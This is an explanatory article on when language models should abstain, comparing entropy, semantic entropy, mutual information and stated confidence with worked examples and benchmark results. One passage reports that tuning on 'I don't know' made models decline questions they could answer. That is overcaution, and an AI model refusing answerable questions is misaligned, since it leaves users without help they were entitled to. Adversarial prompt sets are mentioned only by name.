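# When should a language model decline to answer? Entropy, mutual information, stated confidence and hedging compared, with and without RLHF

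## Abstention, uncertainty signals and RLHF

Chat assistants built on large language models reply fluently to almost any question, including questions on which they have no reliable information. Abstention means that the model instead says it does not know or cannot help, or that a system around the model withholds the answer. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a matter of degree. A flat "I don't know" is full abstention, while a reply that sets out several views without choosing one, or that answers with a disclaimer, is partial abstention.

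Declining has a price. The user has to look elsewhere, and a model that declined everything would never be wrong and never be of any use. A system that abstains selectively therefore needs an abstention signal, meaning a number that it computes for a question or an answer and compares with a threshold. Four kinds compete for the role:

- entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible answers;
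- mutual information, the part of that spread that comes from ignorance;
- the confidence that the model states when someone asks for it;
- the hedge words, such as "perhaps", in its ordinary replies.

Researchers disagree about which uncertainty signal to use for deciding when a model should decline to answer, and about how much the choice depends on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which is used to train most chat assistants.

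### The reject rule

The theory of abstention is older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best possible rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system, and Hellman and Raviv restated it in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970). The system finds the most likely class for its input and rejects the input if the probability of that class falls below a threshold. How bad an error is relative to a rejection determines the threshold.

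Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none and declining carries a penalty of c, and let p be the probability that the best available answer is right. Answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, which is lower than the penalty for declining when p is greater than 1 − c. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when p exceeds 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this same case to show that the rule requires only knowing whether p is above the threshold, so it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. An exam that gives one point for a right answer, minus four for a wrong one and zero for a blank has the same break-even point, because p − 4(1 − p) is positive only when p exceeds 0.8.

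The penalty for declining can vary by question. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input, so a system could apply one threshold to drug doses and another to film trivia. The penalty for an error can also vary. In the general version set out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), the system calculates the expected loss of its best answer and declines if that loss exceeds the penalty for declining.

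Often nobody can say how bad declining is compared with a wrong answer, for instance because a misdiagnosis and a referral to a doctor have no common unit. Franc and colleagues consider two other formulations. An operator may fix a tolerable error rate and ask for as many answers as possible, or fix the coverage (the share of questions that the system answers) and ask for as few errors as possible. They prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank the inputs by expected loss and decline those above a threshold that depends on the formulation.

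All this assumes that the system has the right probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifiers for remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, as those of language models normally do.

### Three failures

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, applied Chow's idea to language models and distinguished three failures that abstention might prevent. The first is a wrong answer to a question that has a correct one, such as a trivia question. The second is an invented answer to an unanswerable question, such as their example "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" The third is an unsafe reply, which they study with adversarial prompts written to draw harmful content out of a model that would normally refuse.

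The reject rule applies to the first failure without changes. It can be extended to the second, since every concrete answer to an unanswerable question is wrong and p should be zero, though a model may still put most of its probability on one invented answer. It fits the third badly. Accurate instructions for making a poison are harmful because they are accurate, so the system should use the probability and severity of harm rather than the probability of being right. Wen and colleagues distinguish similarly between a model's knowledge, the answerability of the query and human values, and remark that the last two are hard to express as model confidence.

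Papers define "hallucination" differently. Tomani and colleagues use the word only for the second failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any content that is factually incorrect or ungrounded, which includes most of the first failure too. Two papers that report success at "detecting hallucinations" may therefore have tested different things.

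### From token probabilities to a chat model

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, but it does not supply Chow's p directly. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684.

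That figure is the probability of a string of words, not the probability that the string is true. "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer, yet they split the probability between them. Long replies have low products simply because they contain more factors. Kang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary classification, in which a single probability distribution covers a fixed list of labels. A language model has no such list for open questions, so each signal is a different attempt to derive a substitute for p from what the model does produce.

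A base model is trained only to predict text, which pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies with which words follow one another in the training text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as a quiz sheet would. To turn it into a chat model, developers first tune it on examples of good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use preference optimisation, which usually requires the supervised stage first, as Wen and colleagues note. In RLHF, people compare replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model until its replies score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which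 the reward depends on whether the final answer passes a check.

These stages change behaviour a great deal. Tomani and colleagues gave adversarial prompts to three 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. On the AttaQ prompt set, the base version gave safe replies 7.4% of the time, a version with only supervised tuning (Vicuna) 54.1%, and the RLHF version 92.1%. On a second set, AutoDAN, the figures were 9.0%, 11.5% and 92.5%. Different teams trained the two tuned versions on different data, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

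Developers can also train models directly to abstain, though the studies in Wen and colleagues' survey report mixed results. One group replaced a model's wrong or uncertain replies with "I don't know", tuned the model on the result and got better abstention. Others found that this kind of supervised tuning made models decline questions they could have answered, and used DPO to correct this. Another group designed a reward that ranks declining above a wrong answer. A chat model's refusals therefore partly reflect what its developers rewarded, so they are not direct evidence of uncertainty. Token probabilities may be misleading for a similar reason, because preference tuning trains the model to produce high-scoring replies rather than to match the frequencies of text.

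### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers 80% confidence, four in five of them are correct. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones.

How well a model is calibrated doesn't determine whether its confidence is useful for abstention. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since none of the answers at 97% is correct, but a threshold at 98% separates right from wrong perfectly. A model that is right on 80% of questions and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for abstention because no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

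No one could have set the right threshold for the first model in advance. An operator who weighs the harm of wrong answers against that of abstentions, as Chow did, and arrives at 80% will let through all of the model's wrong answers. The operator has to find the 98% threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers. Franc and colleagues show that a score is sufficient for building the optimal strategy if it ranks inputs correctly by expected loss, whatever its scale. Poor calibration can therefore often be repaired with some labelled data. Rescaling can't repair poor discrimination, because a rescaling that keeps the order of the scores also keeps the mistakes in that order. Repairing calibration this way assumes that the questions in use resemble the labelled ones, and a 98% threshold between scores of 97% and 99% leaves little room for drift.

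The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4, five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83. The 99/97 model has a perfect score of 1, and the model that gives 80% to everything scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

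An AUROC measures how well a signal separates two specific categories. Tomani and colleagues compute it for correct versus incorrect answers, answerable versus unanswerable questions, and safe versus unsafe replies, and the same signal can score quite differently on each.

### What declining buys

The accuracy-rejection curve shows how many errors remain after the system declines a given share of questions, which AUROC does not measure. The system declines its least confident answers first, and the curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share declined.

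As an example of one point on such a curve, suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right and the system declines 10, of which 6 are wrong and 4 are right. That leaves 76 right answers out of 90, or 84.4%. Declining 10 at random would leave accuracy at 80% on average, and a perfect signal would decline 10 wrong answers and raise it to 88.9%. The system's signal therefore achieves half the possible gain. Kang and colleagues describe the prediction–rejection ratio, which makes this comparison over the whole curve, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect signal.

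Whether the trade was worthwhile again depends on how bad a refusal is compared with an error. If a refusal counts as a fifth of an error, the total penalty falls from 20 to 16 (14 errors, plus 10 refusals at 0.2 each). Wen and colleagues list a measure called effective reliability, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a share of all questions. It rises slightly, from 60% to 62%.

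Tomani and colleagues ran an RLHF version of Llama 2 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and ranked its answers by semantic entropy, which is entropy counted over meanings instead of strings. The model began at 84.4% accuracy. Declining the most uncertain 5% of answers raised this to 86.0%, and declining 25% raised it to 92.6%. These gains are useful, but the percentages also imply that about 15 of every 25 answers declined at the higher rate were correct. Compared with answering everything, declining 25% is worthwhile only if a refusal is less than about two fifths as bad as an error, which may well be true in a medical setting but probably isn't in a pub quiz.

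### The four signals side by side

The choice of signal depends partly on access to the model. Kang and colleagues call a model black-box if outsiders see only its text, grey-box if they also see some internal numbers such as token probabilities, and white-box if they can inspect its internal workings. A company that uses someone else's model through a paid service may have only black-box access. The amount of computation also matters, since each additional sampled reply means running the model again. Tomani and colleagues object to asking a model for its confidence partly because doing so takes extra computation, whereas counting hedge words requires only the reply the user would get anyway.

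P(True) is a variant of stated confidence that uses the probability a model assigns to the word "true" when evaluating a proposed answer. Kang and colleagues class it as black-box, but computing it this way requires access to a token probability.

| Signal | What it reads | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Spread of probability over possible answers | Token probabilities; several samples for open questions | Several replies per question; grouping them by meaning adds a further step |
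| Mutual information | The part of the spread due to ignorance | Several models or varied runs of one; some estimators use only sampled replies | Running several models, or one model many times |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase given on request | An extra question and its reply; token probabilities for P(True) | A short additional exchange |
| Hedging in ordinary replies | Number of hedge words | Only the reply | A word count |

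## The case for entropy: measure how much the model's answers vary

The argument for entropy is that a language model's output distribution already contains the information needed to decide when to abstain. A model tends to give the same answer each time it is asked about a fact that appeared often in its training data, but its answers vary when it has nothing reliable to draw on. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call the resulting errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

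If most errors look like this, an operator can find them by sampling several answers to each question and measuring how much the answers vary. The operator doesn't have to ask the model how confident it is, and needs questions with known answers only to choose the threshold for declining.

### Likelihood and predictive entropy

The cheapest score of this family is the negative log-likelihood of a single reply. For a question x and a reply s with tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

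NLL(s) = −Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | x, s₁…sᵢ₋₁).

A higher negative log-likelihood means a less likely reply. A reply with probability 0.684, for instance, has a negative log-likelihood of 0.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Computing it takes one reply and its token probabilities, which the model produces anyway.

Predictive entropy is the average of this quantity over every reply that the model could give:

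PE(x) = −Σₛ P(s | x) log P(s | x).

Entropy is zero when one reply has all the probability and log n when n replies are equally likely. Summing over all possible strings is infeasible, so in practice the software samples several replies and averages their negative log-likelihoods. This again requires token probabilities, as well as one run of the model per sample.

Both scores count paraphrases as different outcomes, so a model that varies only its phrasing looks uncertain. Semantic entropy avoids this by summing over meanings c:

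SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x),

where P(c | x) is the total probability of all the replies that express the meaning c.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. It replies "Canberra" three times, "It is Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" four times. The entropy over the four wordings, with shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, is 1.28 nats. The first three wordings mean the same thing, so there are only two meanings, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, is 0.67 nats. That is still close to the maximum for two meanings (0.69), which correctly reflects that the model is uncertain between two cities. If all ten replies had named Canberra in different wordings, the semantic entropy would have been zero.

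### Grouping answers by meaning

A program needs a test for whether two replies mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues use two-way entailment, which treats two replies as equivalent if each implies the other.

1. The software samples ten replies at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's own token probabilities unsharpened. It also draws one reply at a low temperature, which stands for the model's actual answer and which the researchers grade.
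2. The first sampled reply starts the first group.
3. For each later reply, a second language model judges whether that reply implies the first member of an existing group, and whether that member implies the reply.
4. If both judgments are "entailment", the reply joins the group. A reply that matches no group starts a new one.

The judge sees the question as well as the two replies, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France. It has to check implication in both directions because one answer can be more precise than the other. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a march written for a coronation, where "queen elizabeth ii" implies "queen elizabeth" but not the reverse.

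This strictness sometimes causes errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The procedure put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. The judge also makes plain mistakes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human rater's and found that two-way entailment agreed with the rater on roughly 80 to 90% of answer pairs. Research groups also use different judges. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, while *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses RoBERTa, a small entailment model, because the more common DeBERTa would not run in its software environment.

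### One name, several estimators

Papers use the term "semantic entropy" for several ways of computing a number from these groups. Suppose that in the Canberra example the model gives the four wordings probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.50 belongs to replies that were not sampled. The two groups then have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20.

- *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes an estimator that treats the groups as random draws from the distribution over meanings. A plain average of their negative log-probabilities gives 1.41.
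- The benchmark LM-Polygraph, which Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, weights each group's negative log-probability by its share of the samples. This gives 1.37.
- The main estimator of Farquhar and colleagues first rescales the group probabilities so that they sum to 1, here to 0.6 and 0.4, and then applies the entropy formula. This gives 0.67.
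- Their "discrete" version ignores the token probabilities and uses the counts, six and four, which also gives 0.67. It works on models that return only text, and they found that it performed about as well.

A threshold tuned for one estimator therefore won't work for another. The ranking of questions can also change, because rescaling discards the probability of unsampled replies. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues construct two cases with the same semantic entropy, though unsampled replies hold 20% of the probability in one and 60% in the other. Their variant, evidential semantic entropy, keeps the unsampled probability and counts it as ignorance.

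### Evidence from selective answering

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six chat or instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models answered questions from five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and school arithmetic, in one sentence each and without supporting text. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

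These models are old, and the comparison left out the simplest baseline, the likelihood of the answer itself. Vashurin and colleagues included it when they tested two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, on four question-answering datasets and scored each signal by the prediction–rejection ratio. Sequence likelihood, which ranks replies exactly as the negative log-likelihood does, averaged 0.48 on Mistral and 0.43 on Stable LM, compared with 0.43 and 0.35 for semantic entropy.

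Much of the gap came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where Stable LM scored 0.52 with likelihood and 0.22 with semantic entropy. A multiple-choice reply is a single letter, so there are no paraphrases to merge, and sampling ten letters gives a noisy estimate of a probability that the software could have read directly. But likelihood also did better on TriviaQA, by 0.63 to 0.58 on Mistral and by 0.56 to 0.53 on Stable LM. Semantic entropy did better on translation and summarisation, averaging 0.25 against 0.12 on Stable LM and 0.23 against 0.18 on Mistral.

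Variation among samples is still a strong signal in this benchmark, even where semantic entropy is not the best measure of it. DegMat averages a graded similarity over all pairs of sampled answers instead of grouping them. It scored 0.67 on TriviaQA with Mistral and 0.63 with Stable LM, better than likelihood with both models. DegMat may do well because it keeps the difference between a near-paraphrase and a flat contradiction, which hard groups discard.

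Vashurin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini as a black box, using the counting version of semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.57, while the best of six ways of asking the model for its confidence scored 0.55. On MMLU, semantic entropy scored only 0.29, and five of those six methods scored between 0.37 and 0.44.

The most recent broad comparison, by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, favours entropy with some reservations. It tested eight methods on ten base and tuned models and four datasets, taking five samples per question and asking for the shortest possible answers. Their evidential variant of semantic entropy beat every other method in a significant majority of the 40 experiments, though often by little. On TriviaQA with the base version of Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.817 for ordinary semantic entropy and 0.799 for entropy over strings. On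 a set of Google search questions, entropy over strings was slightly ahead of ordinary semantic entropy (0.767 to 0.755), presumably because very short answers leave little room for paraphrase. P(True) had been a weak competitor in earlier comparisons, but with the chat version of Llama 2 13B it reached 0.821 on TriviaQA, well above the 0.746 of semantic entropy.

### The effect of reply length

A reply's negative log-likelihood grows with each token, so a threshold on it partly sorts replies by length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token reply has a probability of 0.59 and a fifty-token reply 0.005.

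The usual correction is length normalisation, which divides the negative log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the result. Farquhar and colleagues use length normalisation inside semantic entropy and concede that it has "little theoretical justification". It can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a twenty-token reply has nineteen routine tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and a date token with a probability of 0.2. Its average negative log-likelihood is 0.09, lower than the 0.105 of a three-token reply whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9, so the reply with the guessed date is rated as safer.

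Vashurin and colleagues pooled the results of their two base models over all the question-answering, translation and summarisation tasks and sorted them by the length of the output. Some of the prediction–rejection ratios were:

| Signal | 1–2 characters | 25–85 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity (length-normalised) | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
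| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| DegMat | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Likelihood is the best of these signals for the shortest replies and the worst, or nearly the worst, for the longest, and normalising it doesn't fix this. The comparison confounds length with task, since the shortest outputs are mostly letters answering multiple-choice exam questions and many of the longest are summaries or worked arithmetic. Even so, Vashurin and colleagues seem right to recommend the likelihood score, which takes little compute, for short answers and sampling, which takes more, for longer ones.

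Neither kind of score works unchanged on a reply of several paragraphs, because two samples may cover different facts without disagreeing about any of them. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this average beat both P(True) and asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only when the system declined more than a fifth of the claims.

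*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a linear classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations, so no extra sampling is needed once the classifier is trained. In a later test on four models, the probe was less accurate than semantic entropy itself, with an average AUROC of 0.745 on TriviaQA compared with 0.826.

### Errors that the model repeats

Entropy can mislead. It may be high only because the question has several right answers, which is the main reason for using mutual information instead. It may also be low because the model gives the same wrong answer every time, which is the more serious objection for anyone who wants few errors.

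In one such case from Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, the tuned version of Falcon 40B named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff. The right answer is Wilkie Collins, but the sampled answers all fell into one group, so the semantic entropy was zero. It was also zero when the model correctly gave "albedo" as the term for the reflectivity of a heavenly body. No threshold on semantic entropy would make the model decline the first question and answer the second. The evidential variant ranks the two correctly (0.47 for Dickens, 0.28 for albedo) because the model put more probability on unsampled replies in the Dickens case. This helps only when the model gives some probability to replies outside the sampled group.

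Farquhar and colleagues excluded from their claims for semantic entropy both errors that a model learns from bad training data and systematic failures of reasoning. They argued that these need separate treatment. Their tests nevertheless counted wrong answers of every kind, and semantic entropy still outperformed methods that can in principle detect consistent errors. They inferred that confabulations made up a large part of the errors of the models of the time.

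That inference may not hold for other models and questions. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the definition of entropy does not guarantee it. They show that a score's AUROC can differ from 0.5 by at most √(I / (2p(1 − p))), where I is the information the score carries about whether the answer is correct and p is the model's accuracy. With an accuracy of 50% and 0.005 nats of information, for example, the AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. They then construct a model for which the information carried by entropy can be made arbitrarily small. The model chooses between a right and a wrong reply that diverge at one decisive point and continue equally smoothly afterwards, so the entropy looks the same in both cases.

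The proof shows only that such a model is possible, so we need experiments to learn how often real models behave this way. Srey and colleagues found that predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.735 on TriviaQA with Qwen-3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, its AUROC fell to 0.339, which means that wrong answers usually had lower entropy than right ones. With Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, the AUROC on PopQA was 0.871, so an operator who had tested only one of these models would have learned little about the other.

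Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, examined how repeated errors affect a working abstention rule. They tested four small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B) on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). For a given target error rate, they chose the most permissive threshold that met the target on one part of the questions, then measured the error rate among accepted answers on another part.

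Many of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero. If 400 answers have zero entropy and 80 of them are wrong, even the strictest threshold leaves an error rate of 20% unless the model declines every question. Phillips and colleagues found a similar floor with Ministral on BioASQ, where no threshold on the entropy-based scores brought the error rate under 15% while the model still answered a meaningful share of the questions. Thresholds tuned to stricter targets produced error rates well above those targets.

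Their remedy is a correctness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations just before it answers to predict whether the answer will be right. The probe learns from questions with known answers. A second classifier combines its output with the entropy score. The results below show the effect on TriviaQA of adding the probe to semantic entropy. The target gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between the target and actual error rates for targets from 5 to 30%.

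| Model | AUROC, entropy alone | AUROC, with probe | Target gap, entropy alone | Target gap, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.863 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.910 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.785 | 21.5 | 5.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.796 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The benefit is much less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in five and lowered it in seven, and it narrowed the target gap in only five. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, since each test set held about 150 questions. The large and consistent gains came from adding the probe to weaker scores. On TriviaQA, adding it to the length-normalised negative log-likelihood raised the average AUROC from 0.646 to 0.806, but the probe alone scored 0.801.

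So the floor is real, and the proposed repair greatly helps some models (Gemma's target gap on TriviaQA shrank by nearly three quarters) but not others. The repair also needs labelled answers, so it loses one of entropy's advantages. Farquhar and colleagues found that their own trained classifier did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Phillips and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so their results don't show how well the repair would work on other kinds of question.

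## The case for mutual information: separate ignorance from ambiguity

A model's answers can vary because it does not know the answer or because the question has several correct answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. People with type 1 diabetes lack one hormone, insulin, so a model that names different hormones on different runs is missing a fact. Type 2 diabetes has several standard medications, including metformin and sulfonylureas, so a model that alternates between them may know the subject well. Entropy is high in both cases, so a system that abstains on high entropy would decline the second question even if the model could answer it correctly.

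Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. More training can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. The argument for mutual information is that only epistemic uncertainty should make a model decline. If metformin and sulfonylureas are both right answers, then p in Chow's reject rule, the probability that the answer is correct, is 1 for either of them, however the model divides its probability between them. Declining is also a poor response to a vague question such as "Who is the president of this country?", because the system could ask which country the user means.

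### Splitting entropy into two parts

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty needs several models, called an ensemble. Let p_θ(y) be the probability that member θ gives to answer y, with answers grouped by meaning, and let p̄(y) be the average over the members. The total uncertainty is the entropy of that average, H(p̄). It has two parts:

H(p̄) = E_θ[H(p_θ)] + I(Y; θ).

The first part is the expected entropy within members, which measures how undecided each one is on its own. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. To see why it measures disagreement, take the average divergence of the members from their mean:

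E_θ Σ p_θ(y) log [p_θ(y) / p̄(y)] = E_θ Σ p_θ(y) log p_θ(y) − Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y).

The right-hand side, H(p̄) minus the expected entropy, is the mutual information. The left-hand side is zero when all members have the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ more.

Suppose two models answer a question with two candidate answers, A and B. If one model always answers A and the other always answers B, their average gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.69 nats. Each model's own entropy is 0, so the mutual information is also 0.69. If instead both models answer A half the time and B half the time, the total entropy is still 0.69, but so is each model's own entropy, and the mutual information is 0. On the usual interpretation, the high mutual information in the first case reflects missing knowledge, while in the second case the models have learned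 that A and B are both good answers.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind this interpretation. The members of an ensemble learn from the same data but start from different random values. If training succeeds, they all converge on the true distribution of answers, so they agree, and any entropy left in their answers comes from the question itself. If training fails, they end up with different guesses. But if the members all learn the same misconception, the mutual information is zero, so this signal misses repeated errors just as entropy does.

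### Finding an ensemble

Training several large models from scratch is too expensive for almost everyone. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the mutual information between an answer and a model's parameters has no tractable estimator at this scale. Researchers have tried several cheaper sources of variation, with very different results.

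In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) trained five LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights added to an existing model) for each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B, using different random seeds. They took one answer from each adapter and computed the entropy over the answers' meanings. Each ensemble member gives a single fixed answer and so has no entropy of its own, so the ensemble's entropy is essentially all mutual information. On TriviaQA, the ensemble's entropy predicted wrong answers no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.499 and 0.498, while entropy over repeated samples from one model scored up to 0.731 on Llama and 0.636 on Gemma. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the ensemble did slightly better than sampling (0.598 against 0.533 on Llama, and 0.500 against 0.383 on Gemma), though both did badly.

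Hou and colleagues made an ensemble from one model, GPT-3.5, by varying the worked examples in its prompt. The expected entropy within members averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions, but in a good ensemble it would be higher for the ambiguous ones.

Tomov and colleagues instead treated three models from different companies (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B) as a single ensemble. Its mutual information scored 0.85 on TriviaQA, where 0.5 is chance. This score is not quite comparable with the other results, because Tomov and colleagues ranked questions by how much probability the models gave to the right answer instead of sorting answers into right and wrong. The gap between 0.85 and 0.50 is still large, probably because adapters on one model share nearly all of its weights and therefore its mistakes. Mutual information seems to need models that were trained separately,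 so the operator has to run several of them on every question.

Grünefeld and colleagues avoid the ensemble by measuring variance instead of entropy. They use the squared length of the gradient of an output's probability to approximate how much that probability would change if the model's parameters shifted slightly. They tested this on the written reasoning of five small models solving arithmetic and logic problems. Classifiers that used only this epistemic estimate were slightly worse at predicting which final answers were wrong than classifiers that used only an aleatoric measure, the best of which reached an AUROC of 0.78. This counts somewhat against the view that only ignorance matters, although separating ignorance from ambiguity should help less on problems with a single right answer.

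### Varying the question instead of the model

The method that Hou and colleagues propose, input clarification ensembling, leaves the model alone. A second language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "This country refers to the US", and the first model answers each clarified version ten times. With C standing for the clarification, the entropy again has two parts:

H(Y) = E_C[H(Y | C)] + I(Y; C).

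The algebra is the same as before, but the two parts swap meanings. Suppose the clarifications of the president question name two countries, and the model gives one president for each with complete certainty. The total entropy is 0.69 nats, the mutual information is 0.69 and the remainder is 0. These values would indicate ignorance in an ensemble of models, but here they indicate ambiguity, because the model's answer depends only on what the question means. An abstention rule should therefore use the remainder, and high mutual information should lead the system to ask the user for clarification. Anyone comparing papers on "mutual information" has to check which variable the researchers changed.

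The method detects ambiguity reasonably well. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, where annotators marked the ambiguous questions, its mutual information separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. With clarifications taken from the dataset's own annotations, the AUROC rose to 0.898. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in writing good clarifications. Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA are subtle enough that people notice them only after reading a Wikipedia page or two.

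*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) kept the clarifications but replaced the hard groups of meanings with graded similarity. Its method, spectral uncertainty, converts each answer into a vector, builds a matrix of the similarities between answers, and divides it by the number of answers. It then computes the von Neumann entropy, which is the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. Identical answers (k = 1) give an entropy of 0, unrelated answers (k = 0) give 0.69, and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.33.

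They tested it on AmbigQA and on AmbigInst, a synthetic set of ambiguous instructions. The AUROCs for detecting ambiguity were:

| Signal | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.606 | 0.559 |
| Clarification ensembling | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| Spectral uncertainty | 0.692 | 0.604 | 0.864 | 0.860 |

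The improvement is large on the synthetic instructions and small on real questions with the stronger model.

Both groups predicted wrong answers from the total uncertainty, which includes the ambiguity, so none of this shows that the remainder is a good abstention signal. On TriviaQA with Phi-4, total spectral uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.895 for clarification ensembling and 0.847 for semantic entropy. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, it scored 0.816, slightly behind clarification ensembling. These are good results, but they required as many as 100 answers per question, compared with ten for semantic entropy. Hou and colleagues concede that their remainder departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, and they concentrate on the aleatoric part.

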